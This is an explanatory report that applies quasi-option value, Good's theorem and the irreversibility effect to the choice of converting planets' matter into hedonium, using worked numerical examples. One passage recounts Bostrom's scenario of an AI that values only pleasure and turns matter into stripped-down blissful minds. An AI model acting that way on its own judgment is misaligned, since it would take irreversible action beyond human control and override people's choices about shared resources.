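# Quasi-option value and the irreversibility effect in decisions to convert matter into optimized experience

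## The choice between converting matter into hedonium and waiting

Hedonium is a hypothetical material arranged to produce as much pleasant experience as possible per unit of resources. Some philosophers and futurists discuss it as something a very advanced civilisation, or an AI acting for one, might make out of planets and stars. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, it is hard to think of a better use for the same matter and energy. But converting matter and usable energy into hedonium might be hard or impossible to undo, and nobody knows whether the result would feel anything.

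Since the 1970s, economists have studied irreversible choices like this one, which people must often make before they know the relevant facts. They wrote about dams, forests and mines, and none of the economists named below wrote about hedonium. The definitions and theorems come from their work, and the application to conversion is an illustration.

### What hedonium is

The word "hedonium" goes back to Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium*. Shulman asked how much pleasure per joule computing hardware would yield if it were designed purely to produce pleasure, and whether hardware designed purely for pain ("dolorium") would yield as much pain.

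In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described how an AI that valued only pleasure might maximize it. The AI would run digital minds in states of euphoria and omit whatever euphoria did not require. It might simulate the brain's reward circuitry without memory, perception or language. It might also simulate that circuitry only coarsely, look up stored answers instead of computing them afresh, or let many minds share most of the same machinery. Each method yields more pleasure per unit of resources, provided the AI's definition of pleasure is right.

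Hedonium is easily confused with computronium and utilitronium. Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as possible. The blissful minds in Bostrom's scenario run on it, but it could equally be used to factor large numbers. Utilitronium is matter arranged to produce whatever a utilitarian counts as good, which need not involve pleasure if the utilitarian cares about satisfied preferences. The glossary on the discussion site LessWrong describes hedonium as the hedonist's version of utilitronium. It reports that, among people who think a happiness-maximising AI would fill the universe with hedonium, some would welcome that outcome, while others find it awful and take this as proof that happiness cannot be all that matters. The discussion below sets that disagreement aside and assumes that the pleasure would be worth having if it existed.

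It also assumes that pleasure comes in amounts that people can add up, which is not obvious. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, asked what a unit of pleasure in optimised hardware would be. One candidate is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that a subject can detect. Knutsson worries that a machine built to accumulate just noticeable differences might look more like a cheat than a very happy being. Nobody has solved this problem, and every number given below for the value of hedonium depends on assuming some solution.

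### A bet on a theory of consciousness

The case for hedonium rests on efficiency. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that evolution gave humans pleasure only insofar as it helped them reproduce. Hunger regulates the enjoyment of food, and boredom and tolerance reduce the enjoyment of nearly everything else. A designer of minds could remove those limits. But the argument depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that a suitably built AI could be conscious. If that assumption is false, anyone who converts matter into hedonium will have built a very large machine running calculations about pleasure that nobody feels, and the converted matter may be worth nothing.

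How good the bet looks depends on one's theory of consciousness.

Computational functionalists hold that a system is conscious because of the computations it carries out, whatever it is made of, so hedonium could feel pleasure if it ran the right ones. Marcus Hutter took a strong form of this position in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), asserting that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious and that consciousness survives a change of substrate. Even if he is right, hedonium might not be conscious, because in Bostrom's description it has lost most of what makes a mind intelligent.

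Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on features of living tissue that computation does not reproduce. If they are right, hedonium made of processors would feel nothing, however accurate the simulation, and only hedonium made of something like living cells could feel anything.

Illusionists deny that experience has the private, indescribable quality that seems to set it apart from processes in the brain. They hold that feeling pleasure is just being in a state that plays a certain role in the system. If they are right, hedonium could feel pleasure in the only sense there is. Which of these states deserve to count would still be an open question, and partly one about values.

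In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, most participants favoured the view that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, though the question is far from settled. One argument for this view was that engineers could replace a conscious brain part by part with artificial components. Considerations against it included theories on which consciousness requires a biological substrate, and the possibility that nobody has thought of the right theory yet.

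Observing a system's behavior does not settle the disagreement between functionalists and biological naturalists. Many scientists infer that an animal has feelings when it seeks out a drug such as morphine or cocaine, which has no food value, because unconscious instinct does not easily explain the attraction. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simple, entirely deterministic artificial agent that shows a similar preference. A functionalist can take this result as a hint that the agent feels something, while a biological naturalist can take it as a reason to trust the test less.

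Converting matter into hedonium is therefore a bet that machines of the relevant kind can feel, and that this particular machine still can after its designers have removed everything they thought unnecessary. Someone could be confident of the first and doubt the second.

### The valley

*Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) traces the idea of quasi-option value partly to a dam that developers proposed on the Snake River in Idaho in the middle of the twentieth century. Cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam even after allowing for uncertainty, but it gave no weight to the fact that the dam would destroy a wild river for centuries. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) complained that decades of writing on water projects contained almost nothing about the losses from destroying the natural environment. Two years later, *Environmental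 Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) provided a way to account for irreversibility in such decisions, as did Claude Henry in the same year.

Their model has a tract of wild land and two periods, now and later. A planner can develop the land now, which is irreversible, or leave it wild and choose again later. The planner does not yet know what the wild land is worth, but may find out in the meantime. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give an example of such a discovery. In a remote part of Mexico that was due for development, botanists found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting. A successful cross with ordinary corn might have saved American farmers about $4 billion a year. A planner who had cleared the area a few years earlier would never have learned of the plant.

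OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a planner three choices: develop the land now, protect it for good, or wait. It illustrates them with a forest and invented numbers. Keeping the forest yields 320 in total if it turns out to be ecologically valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary, while clearing it later yields 140 in either case. Only a planner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it proves ordinary.

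Waiting has this special value only when there is irreversibility, uncertainty and a prospect of learning. If development were reversible, the planner could develop today and restore the valley if that proved to be a mistake. Without uncertainty, the planner would have nothing to learn by waiting. The prospect of learning is the easiest condition to overlook, but a planner who will know no more in fifty years than today will only face the same choice later. Costello and Kolstad stress that uncertainty alone is not enough. For hedonium, the prospect of learning is the most doubtful condition, because some philosophers think nobody can ever establish from outside whether a system is conscious.

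The same three acts are available for conversion. One can convert the resources now, or commit them now to the best use that does not depend on hedonium being conscious, such as supporting ordinary human lives. One can also hold them, unconverted and uncommitted, so that either use stays open.

| | Wild valley | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | A valley and its river | A unit of matter and usable energy |
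| Irreversible act | Building the dam | Converting |
| Commitment the other way | Permanent protection | Other use |
| Waiting | Leaving it wild for now | Holding |
| Unknown | What the wild valley is worth | Whether hedonium would be conscious |
| Source of learning | Research on its species | Research on consciousness |
| Return while waiting | Fish, scenery, clean water | None, and possibly a loss |

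In the valley, the uncertainty is about the value of what development would destroy, whereas with hedonium it is about the value of what conversion would create. This makes no difference to the mathematics, since the unknown in the model of Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, can be the value of an ecosystem or the return on an investment. But it may matter a good deal for how anyone learns the answer. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not one develops, from dependent learning, where only development can produce it. Research on rare plants is independent learning. Their example of dependent learning is offshore oil, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is anything worth drilling for. Hedonium could turn out to be similar, in that some matter would have to be converted to find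 out whether the result is valuable.

The last row of the table is the other loose fit. In the OECD's model, an undeveloped valley keeps its value while the planner waits, so waiting is never worse than protecting the land permanently. Matter on hold produces neither hedonium nor anything else, so committing it to the other use immediately can be better than waiting. The comparison therefore has to include converting the matter into hedonium, committing it to the other use, and waiting.

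### The running example

From here on, this report uses one set of numbers. They are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates.

A unit of resources converted into hedonium is worth 1 if the hedonium is conscious and 0 if it is not. In the other use, the unit is worth 0.3 whether or not hedonium would be conscious. The credence that hedonium would be conscious, meaning the degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), is 0.6.

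The expected value of an act is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Converting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the other use is worth 0.3. If those were the only two acts, conversion would be the better choice as long as the credence stayed above 0.3.

Now suppose the decision-maker learns whether hedonium is conscious before choosing. With probability 0.6 it is, and the unit goes into hedonium for a value of 1. With probability 0.4 it is not, and the unit goes to the other use for a value of 0.3. The expected value is 0.72, which is 0.12 more than converting at once, because the unit is no longer wasted when hedonium is not conscious.

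Real evidence is seldom that clean, so the decision-maker has to use Bayesian updating to revise the credence. For example, a test might come out positive for 80% of conscious systems and 20% of unconscious ones. In 100 equally likely situations, 60 with conscious hedonium and 40 without, the test is positive in 48 of the 60 and 8 of the 40. A positive result raises the credence to 48/56, or about 0.86. A negative result lowers it to 12/44, or about 0.27, which is just under the 0.3 threshold, so the other use becomes the better choice. A weaker test, right 70% of the time for both conscious and unconscious systems, would lower the credence only to about 0.39 after a negative result. The decision-maker would then convert the matter whatever the result, so waiting for the test would gain nothing.

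Two of the assumed values are questionable. The 0 ignores the chance that a flawed design would suffer, which would make a failed conversion worse than a waste. The 0.3 is high for the other use, at least by the standards of hedonium's supporters. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If each month of life counts equally, the ratio is 120 to 1, which would put the other use below 0.01. Conversion would then be the better choice at any credence above 0.01, and very little that researchers might discover would change that. The example uses 0.3 because at that value the decision still depends on the answer to the question about consciousness.

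The last factor is time. Discounting means multiplying a later benefit by a discount factor below 1, so that it counts for less than the same benefit now. Economists usually discount because people prefer to have things sooner, or because money invested today grows. For conversion, a more basic reason is that resources may physically dwindle while somebody holds them. The holding cost, written *c*, is the fraction of a resource's eventual value lost per year of holding. With *c* at 1%, ten years of holding leave about 90% of the value. If the answer about consciousness were certain to arrive after exactly ten years, holding would be worth 0.72 × 0.904, or about 0.65, compared with 0.6 for converting now. With *c* at 2%, holding would be worth about 0.59, and converting now would be slightly better.

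## Quasi-option value and the concepts confused with it

In the running example, learning the answer about consciousness before choosing raises the expected value of a unit of resources from 0.6 to 0.72. The difference of 0.12 is the quasi-option value (QOV) of holding, which is the gain that someone who has postponed the irreversible act gets from being able to act on later information. The value of information, the net gain from holding and the real option value are also 0.12 in this example, so they are easily confused with QOV. When holding involves a loss, the four quantities are no longer all equal, and a decision-maker can have a positive QOV and still do best by converting immediately.

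### How economists arrived at the concept

Arrow and Fisher showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its net benefits even for a risk-neutral planner, meaning one who values a gamble at its expected value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will choose the irreversible act more often than they should, again without assuming risk aversion.

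Fisher later remarked in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that generations of cost-benefit analysts, "including the present author", had made this mistake.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that quasi-option value differs from the value of information. Some of its conclusions need changing when a planner can develop any fraction of the land, just as someone might convert some matter and leave the rest. The formulas below assume that conversion is all or nothing.

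### Traeger's decomposition

Traeger compares people who all refrain from acting in the first of two periods but have different expectations about the second. The variable *x*₁ is 1 if a person acts in the first period and 0 if not, and *x*₂ is defined the same way for the second. The act is irreversible, so *x*₂ = 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1. The unknown fact is θ, the first-period payoff is *u*₁, and the discounted second-period payoff is *u*₂. E is the expected value over θ, and max is the maximum over *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1.

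Someone who will learn θ before choosing again can expect

Vˡ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[max *u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)].

Someone who can choose again but will have learned nothing can expect

Vᵖ(0) = *u*₁(0) + max E[*u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)].

Someone who has to act now or never, and does not act, can expect

Vⁿ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)].

The first two expressions differ only in the order of E and max. Someone who learns the answer can pick the best act for it, while someone who doesn't must pick one act without knowing the answer. Acting now leaves nothing to choose later, so it has the same value for all three people: V(1) = *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, θ)].

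Traeger defines the option values as differences between these quantities:

- QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the gain from learning, for someone who has postponed.
- SOV, the simple option value, = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from still being able to act later, with no news expected.
- NPV, the net present value, = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), the usual cost-benefit comparison of acting now with never acting.
- The real option value = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}, the gain from being able to postpone at all, compared with a now-or-never choice.

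The decision rule takes two lines to prove. Acting now is strictly better than postponing exactly when V(1) > Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides gives NPV on the left and QOV + SOV on the right, so one should act now only if NPV exceeds QOV + SOV.

One of Traeger's examples is a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Acting now is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the project passes the usual test. The discount factor for the second period is β. Someone who postpones without learning the payoff will still go ahead, which is worth β × 1, so SOV is β. Someone who learns the payoff before deciding will go ahead only if it is 4, for a net gain of 3 half the time, which is worth 1.5β. QOV is the difference, 0.5β, and postponing with learning is better than acting now whenever 1.5β > 1, or β > 2/3.

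### The running example again

The application to conversion is illustrative and uses assumed numbers. In this example, the act is converting a unit of resources, "never" means committing the unit to the other use today, and the answer about consciousness is certain to arrive after one year of holding the unit. Converting now is worth 0.6 and the other use is worth 0.3, so NPV is 0.30.

With a holding cost of 5%, someone who will learn the answer can expect 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684. Someone who won't learn it will convert at the end of the year anyway, since 0.6 is more than 0.3, and can expect 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. QOV is 0.684 − 0.57 = 0.114 and SOV is 0.57 − 0.30 = 0.27. Their sum, 0.384, exceeds the NPV by 0.084, which is the net gain from holding.

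| | Free holding | 5% holding cost | 20% holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting now | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Holding, with learning | 0.72 | 0.684 | 0.576 |
| Holding, without learning | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Other use now | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| QOV | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.096 |
| SOV | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| NPV | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Net gain from holding | 0.12 | 0.084 | −0.024 |
| Real option value | 0.12 | 0.084 | 0 |

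At a holding cost of 20%, QOV is still 0.096, but holding is a mistake. The break-even holding cost is just under 17%. If no answer were coming, QOV would be zero, and the decision-maker should convert at once even at a holding cost of 5%, because SOV would be 0.27, less than the NPV of 0.30.

The same comparison can be made more quickly. For anyone who would convert later even without news, holding only delays the benefit, which at a 5% discount rate loses 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03. Holding is better when QOV exceeds that loss. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply this reasoning to the wild relative of corn found in Mexico, with partly hypothetical figures. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the tract and only $0.763 billion from preserving it, yet the option value is $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore develop now only if that yields at least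 $0.328 billion more in the first period than preservation would. The $3.111 billion is not a reason to hurry, because a planner who waits can still get it.

In Traeger's model SOV cannot be negative, but for conversion it can, because of the holding cost. If the credence were 0.2 instead of 0.6, someone who held the unit without news would put it to the other use a year late and get 0.285 instead of 0.3, so SOV would be −0.015. The rule then also requires QOV + SOV to exceed zero, as well as NPV, for holding to be the best of the three acts. At a credence of 0.2 it exceeds both, since QOV is 0.133, which makes the sum 0.118, and NPV is −0.1.

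### When an answer is worth nothing

How large QOV is depends on the chance that the answer will change the decision and on how much the change would then save. Write *p* for the credence that hedonium would be conscious and *u* for the value of the other use. If *p* is above *u*, a decision-maker without news converts, and an answer helps only if it is no, which has probability 1 − *p* and saves *u*. If *p* is below *u*, the decision-maker chooses the other use, and an answer helps only if it is yes, which has probability *p* and gains 1 − *u*. With free holding, then,

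QOV = the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *u* and *p* × (1 − *u*).

At *p* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.3 this gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, as before. As *p* rises from 0, QOV climbs to a peak of 0.21 at *p* = 0.3, where converting and the other use look equally good, and then falls back to zero at *p* = 1. The peak need not be at a credence of 0.5. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) finds the same tent shape when it treats QOV as a financial contract whose value depends on a share price.

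Suppose the other use is worth nothing. The expected value is then 0.6 with or without news, because if the answer is no, the matter has no valuable use. QOV is therefore zero, even though the credence is no closer to certainty than before and conversion is just as irreversible. Shulman and Bostrom's ratio of 120 to 1 comes close to this case. If the other use is worth 0.01, QOV is only 0.004, and losing 0.7% of the value by waiting is enough to make converting now the better choice.

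That result depends on a failed conversion being merely useless. Suppose instead that the 0.4 chance of failure divides into a 0.3 chance that the hedonium feels nothing and a 0.1 chance that it suffers, with suffering worth −1. Converting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the decision-maker will learn which of the three outcomes conversion would bring, free holding is still worth 0.72, because they will convert only if it would succeed, and QOV rises from 0.12 to 0.22. Even when the other use is worth nothing, QOV is now 0.10, because learning the outcome before converting can prevent suffering.

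But QOV falls from 0.22 to 0.09 if researchers establish only whether hedonium would be conscious, and not whether it would be happy. Finding that it would be conscious still leaves a one in seven chance of suffering, and the decision-maker would convert anyway. If the matter's other use were worthless, QOV would again be zero. So someone who mainly worries that hedonium might be in pain has little reason to wait for a detector of consciousness that cannot tell pain from pleasure.

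### Weisbrod's option value

Arrow and Fisher added the "quasi" because economists already used the term "option value" for something else. Weisbrod introduced that earlier concept in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), and its standard example is a national park. People who are unsure whether they will ever visit the park might pay to keep it open in case they want to. The most they would pay for that assurance is the option price. Option value, in this sense, is the option price minus the benefit they expect from visits beyond what the visits cost them.

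*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) attributes Weisbrod's option value to risk aversion and Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value to learning. Someone can have an option value in Weisbrod's sense while expecting never to learn anything. *Option demand and consumer's surplus* (Schmalensee, 1972) showed that Weisbrod's option value can be positive, negative or zero, depending on people's preferences and circumstances, so it need not favour preservation.

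The running example assumes no risk aversion, so a 0.6 chance of 1 counts as exactly 0.6. A risk-averse decision-maker might prefer the certain 0.3 from the other use, but this preference would be a reason to give up on hedonium, and it would apply equally if nobody ever learned anything about consciousness.

### The value of information

QOV is the value of information on the condition that one does not develop now. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) suggest measuring it by asking planners what they would pay, under that condition, for news that arrives before their next decision. This condition affects the amount. With a 5% holding cost, a decision-maker bound to hold for the year would pay up to 0.114 for the answer about consciousness. One free to convert today would pay only up to 0.084, because without the answer they would convert and get 0.60 rather than hold and get 0.57. At a 20% holding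 cost, the first would pay up to 0.096 and the second would pay nothing, because they would convert whether or not an answer was coming.

In general, the value of information in the whole problem is max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vᵖ(0)}, and Fisher and Hanemann show that QOV is always at least that large. This bound holds unless one equates the value of information with real option value, as *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* does when it disputes the bound. Real option value also includes the gain from being allowed to wait at all, which can be substantial if a project grows more profitable with time.

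### Real option value

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat an opportunity to invest as a call option, the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher argued in the 1997 paper that their option value and QOV are formally the same. This equivalence was attractive because it would have let environmental economists use the large body of mathematics on financial options. But Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof.

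QOV is measured against the value of postponing without news, while real option value is measured against the best now-or-never choice, which may well be to act now. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, conclude that Fisher had tacitly assumed a planner who would hold off in the first period even without news. The two values can coincide for such a planner, but if the planner would otherwise act at once, Mensink and Requate's correction applies, and real option value equals QOV plus the gain or loss from postponing without news. In the running example with a 5% holding cost, real option value is 0.114 − 0.03 = 0.084.

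In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 this year, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600, and deciding now to build next year is worth 545. Waiting to see the price, and building only if it rises, is worth 773. The real option value is therefore 173, and QOV is about 227.

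The confusion persists in official guidance. The OECD chapter cites Traeger's distinction early on, but then defines QOV as the value of waiting minus the greater of the values of developing now and preserving permanently. That difference is the real option value. The chapter ends by stating that economists came to recognise the two as the same.

Traeger thinks the real option value is the more straightforward guide to whether to wait, since a positive value means that waiting is better. QOV and SOV are more useful for showing where the gain from waiting comes from. That source matters a good deal for conversion, because a sceptic about consciousness research can accept every number in the example except the QOV.

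### The net benefit of preservation

In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that QOV need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out that he had calculated Vˡ(0) − V(1), the net benefit of preserving over developing, and mislabelled it quasi-option value. That difference can be negative even when QOV is positive, as in the last column of the table, where the difference is −0.024 and QOV is 0.096.

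The mistake is easy to repeat in an argument about hedonium. Someone might reason that conversion is irreversible and research could still teach us something, so QOV is positive, and therefore we should wait. The conclusion does not follow, even if everything before it is correct. Arrow and Fisher wrote that the irreversibility of an act does not mean it should not be done. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and one then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs as usual.

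### A correction and not an extra good

Fisher and Hanemann also describe how QOV can serve as a tax on conversion that corrects the choice of a decision-maker who ignores the prospect of news. Without the tax, this decision-maker compares 0.57 for holding with 0.60 for converting and wrongly converts. A tax of 0.114, equal to the QOV, lowers the value of converting to 0.486, so holding is better by 0.084, which is the correct margin. With a 20% holding cost, the comparison is between 0.48 for holding and 0.60 − 0.096 = 0.504 for converting, and the decision-maker correctly converts.

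A decision-maker who has already allowed for learning needs no such tax, because the 0.114 is part of the 0.684 they calculated as the value of holding. Adding it again would give 0.798, which is more than the 0.72 they could expect if somebody told them the answer today for free. Freeman and his critics agreed that QOV is an output of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to it. Unconverted matter doesn't contain quasi-option value the way a forest contains timber, so a list of the benefits of leaving the planets alone should not have a separate line for it.

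The correction matters more in some cases than in others. The OECD chapter reports a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, where giving up a further year of learning accounted for more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. It also reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which QOV justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. The running example is like the forest study. Lowering the value of the other use from 0.3 to 0.01 shrinks QOV thirtyfold, so an argument about what else the matter could do may affect the decision more than an argument about the pace of consciousness research.

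### Why quasi-option value cannot be negative

The proof is a special case of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on a lot of evidence if one based on little can be just as correct relative to that evidence. Good replied that, when evidence is free, choosing after seeing it has at least as high an expected value as choosing before. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

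The stronger test from the running example, positive for 80% of conscious systems and 20% of unconscious ones, shows how the proof works. For each act and each result, multiply the probability of the result by the expected value of the act given that result:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | 0.480 | 0.120 | 0.600 |
| Other use | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.300 |
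| Better act for each result | 0.480 | 0.132 | 0.612 |

Someone who chooses before the test has to take a whole row, and the best row is worth 0.600. Someone who chooses after it can take the larger number in each column. No row can beat the column maxima, because each number in a row is at most the largest in its column. The same holds for any number of acts and results:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(*j*, *k*),

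where f(*j*, *k*) is the entry for act *j* and result *k*. The left side is the value of choosing with the evidence and the right side the value of choosing without it. For someone who is holding, the acts are converting later and the other use later, so the left side minus the right is QOV. A holding cost shrinks every entry by the same proportion and cannot change the sign.

The two sides are equal if one act is at least as good as the others whatever the test result. This is true of the weaker test, which is right 70% of the time, so its QOV is exactly zero. The 80% test has a QOV of only 0.012, a tenth of that of a test that is always right. A holding cost of 2% over the time it takes to run the 80% test would make it not worth waiting for.

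Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out what the proof takes for granted and describes cases where the theorem fails. For conversion, the assumptions come to these:

- The evidence is free. In practice the holder pays for it through the holding cost, which is why a QOV that is never negative does not make holding always right.
- The evidence arrives while one holds, and both acts are still available when it does. If only converting some matter could produce it, a person who held all of theirs would learn nothing and have a QOV of zero.
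- Whoever makes the later choice revises their credence by Bayes' rule and maximizes the same expected value as the person who decided to wait.
- Finding out does not change what the acts are worth. One of Schwarz's counterexamples is a reader who would enjoy a crime novel, but not after learning who the villain is.
- The decision to find out does not affect the facts. In another counterexample, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes, depending on whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window first, and the chooser does better not to look.
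- The possible results are mutually exclusive and cover everything the decision-maker might learn, and the decision-maker has a definite probability for each.

Hedonium does not obviously violate the assumption at issue in Schwarz's crime novel case, since finding out whether a machine can feel pleasure should not change how much pleasure it feels. The assumption about the later choice is much less secure, because the people or AIs who decide what to do with the matter after a long wait may not care about hedonium at all.

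## The irreversibility effect and its conditions

Quasi-option value is never negative, so the prospect of news never makes holding worse. The irreversibility effect, as Henry called it, is the separate claim that someone who expects to learn more about consciousness should convert less matter today, and it needs its own proof. News can also be worth something to a person who has already acted, if they can still respond to it. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) makes this point about pollution control. Later information is worth at least zero in either case, so expecting to learn favours holding over converting only if the information is worth more to someone who has held.

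### Epstein's test

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a way to tell which value is larger. A decision-maker makes a first choice, sees a signal and then chooses again. Epstein fixes the decision-maker's initial beliefs and varies only how informative the signal will be. One signal is more informative than another if anyone, whatever they want, would do at least as well with it. In the running example, the 80% test is more informative than the 70% test, because someone who ran the 80% test and reported the opposite of one result in six, picked at random, would in effect be running the 70% test.

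Write J(*x*, *p*) for the best expected payoff still open to someone who converted an amount *x* at first and has credence *p* when they choose again. For any fixed *x*, J is convex in *p*, meaning that its graph is straight or bends upward, because a person who can pick the best of several acts gets the highest of several straight lines. Now compare converting everything (*x* = 1) with holding everything (*x* = 0):

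D(*p*) = J(1, *p*) − J(0, *p*).

A signal will move the credence from *p* to a new value *p*′, and the possible values of *p*′ average to *p*. The prospect of the signal therefore changes converting's lead over holding by E[D(*p*′)] − D(*p*). If D is concave, meaning that its graph is straight or bends downward, this change is never positive, because the graph's average height at several points is at most its height at their average. A more informative signal spreads the possible credences further apart, so it lowers the lead at least as much. If D is convex, the prospect of a signal favours converting instead. If D is neither, the direction of the change depends on the signal.

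This version, which compares two separate acts, comes from Jones and Ostroy's *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984). Epstein's original version applies the same test to the slope of J as *x* changes slightly. De Lara's *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2018) extends both to any number of possible facts and explains that the test is hard to pass because D is one convex function minus another, which need not be concave or convex.

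### Total conversion passes

Total conversion avoids that difficulty. The rest of this application is illustrative, with the assumed numbers of the running example. Someone who has irreversibly converted everything has nothing left to choose, so J(1, *p*) is just *p*, a straight line. With a 5% holding cost, J(0, *p*) is 0.95 times the larger of *p* and 0.3. The difference is

D(*p*) = the smaller of 0.05*p* and *p* − 0.285,

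which is concave. At a credence of 0.6, D is 0.03, which is how much better converting is when no news is coming. A complete answer would move the credence to 1, where D is 0.05, or to 0, where D is −0.285. The average is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.285 = −0.084, so converting is now worse by the same 0.084 as before.

A straight line minus a convex function is always concave, so the argument works regardless of how much value is lost by holding, what the other use is worth, or whether hedonium might suffer. Epstein proves the all-or-nothing case separately and calls the result trivial.

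The graph of D has a single kink, at *p* = 0.3, and is straight on either side. News whose possible results all fall on one side of the kink, like those of the 70% test, therefore has no effect on the first choice. Epstein notices the same thing in a model of farmland and highways, where blurring two messages together changes nothing if the irreversibility would have constrained the planner after both messages or after neither.

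The effect concerns how much to convert now, not how much is eventually converted. At a credence of 0.2, a decision-maker who expects no news puts the matter to its other use, and nobody ever converts it. One who expects a complete answer in a year holds the matter instead, and has a 20% chance of converting it later. An advocate of hedonium with a sceptical audience therefore has a reason to want the question kept open. At a credence of 0.6, the prospect of an answer instead lowers the chance of eventual conversion from 100% to 60%.

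### Why the answer is all or nothing

So far the decision-maker has had to convert everything or nothing. Suppose they can convert any fraction *x* now and hold the rest. With a 5% holding cost and no news coming, the total is worth 0.60*x* + 0.57(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 1. With a complete answer coming, it is worth 0.60*x* + 0.684(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 0. When every unit of hedonium is worth as much as the one before, the total is linear in *x*, so converting part of the matter is never better than converting all or none of it. The prospect of news therefore either switches the decision from converting everything to converting nothing or, as with a 20% holding cost, leaves it unchanged. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, shows that the irreversibility effect holds generally in this linear case, as it does when the choice is all or nothing.

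Converting only part of the matter now is best only if returns diminish. Suppose holding is free and converting brings an extra early benefit, perhaps because the same machines can do some useful computing before they run anything blissful. The marginal benefit starts at 0.2 per unit of matter and falls linearly, by 0.25 for each unit converted, reaching zero at *x* = 0.8. If no news is coming, the best amount to convert now is therefore 0.8. If a complete answer is coming, each unit converted now forfeits a QOV of 0.12, so conversion should stop where the marginal benefit has fallen to 0.12, at *x* = 0.32. If only the 80% test is coming, the QOV is 0.012 and the best amount is about 0.75.

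Epstein's farmland model is similar. A planner can pave any part of the land now and more of it later, but can't turn highway back into farmland. Both farms and highways have diminishing returns. A planner who expects to learn more should pave less now. The proof requires payoffs that add up across periods, so that early paving affects later welfare only by limiting how much farmland can remain. De Lara notes that with additive payoffs and no such limit, the prospect of information wouldn't affect the first choice.

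### A failure when conversion is partly reversible

The test can fail if someone can take hedonium apart and recover some of its value. Suppose reversal leaves 0.1 per unit, compared with 0.3 for matter that was never converted. Holding is free, the credence is only 0.1, and converting brings a certain early benefit of 0.17 per unit. A signal will move the credence to 0 or 0.2 with equal probability.

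Without the signal, a person who converts gets the 0.17 and then 0.1, whether they keep the hedonium or reverse it, for a total of 0.27. A person who holds puts the matter to its other use and gets 0.30, so holding is better. With the signal, the person who converted reverses if the credence falls to 0 and keeps the hedonium if it rises to 0.2, for an expected total of 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.32. The person who held still gets 0.30, because even a credence of 0.2 is too low to make converting worthwhile. Converting now is therefore better than holding when the signal is expected.

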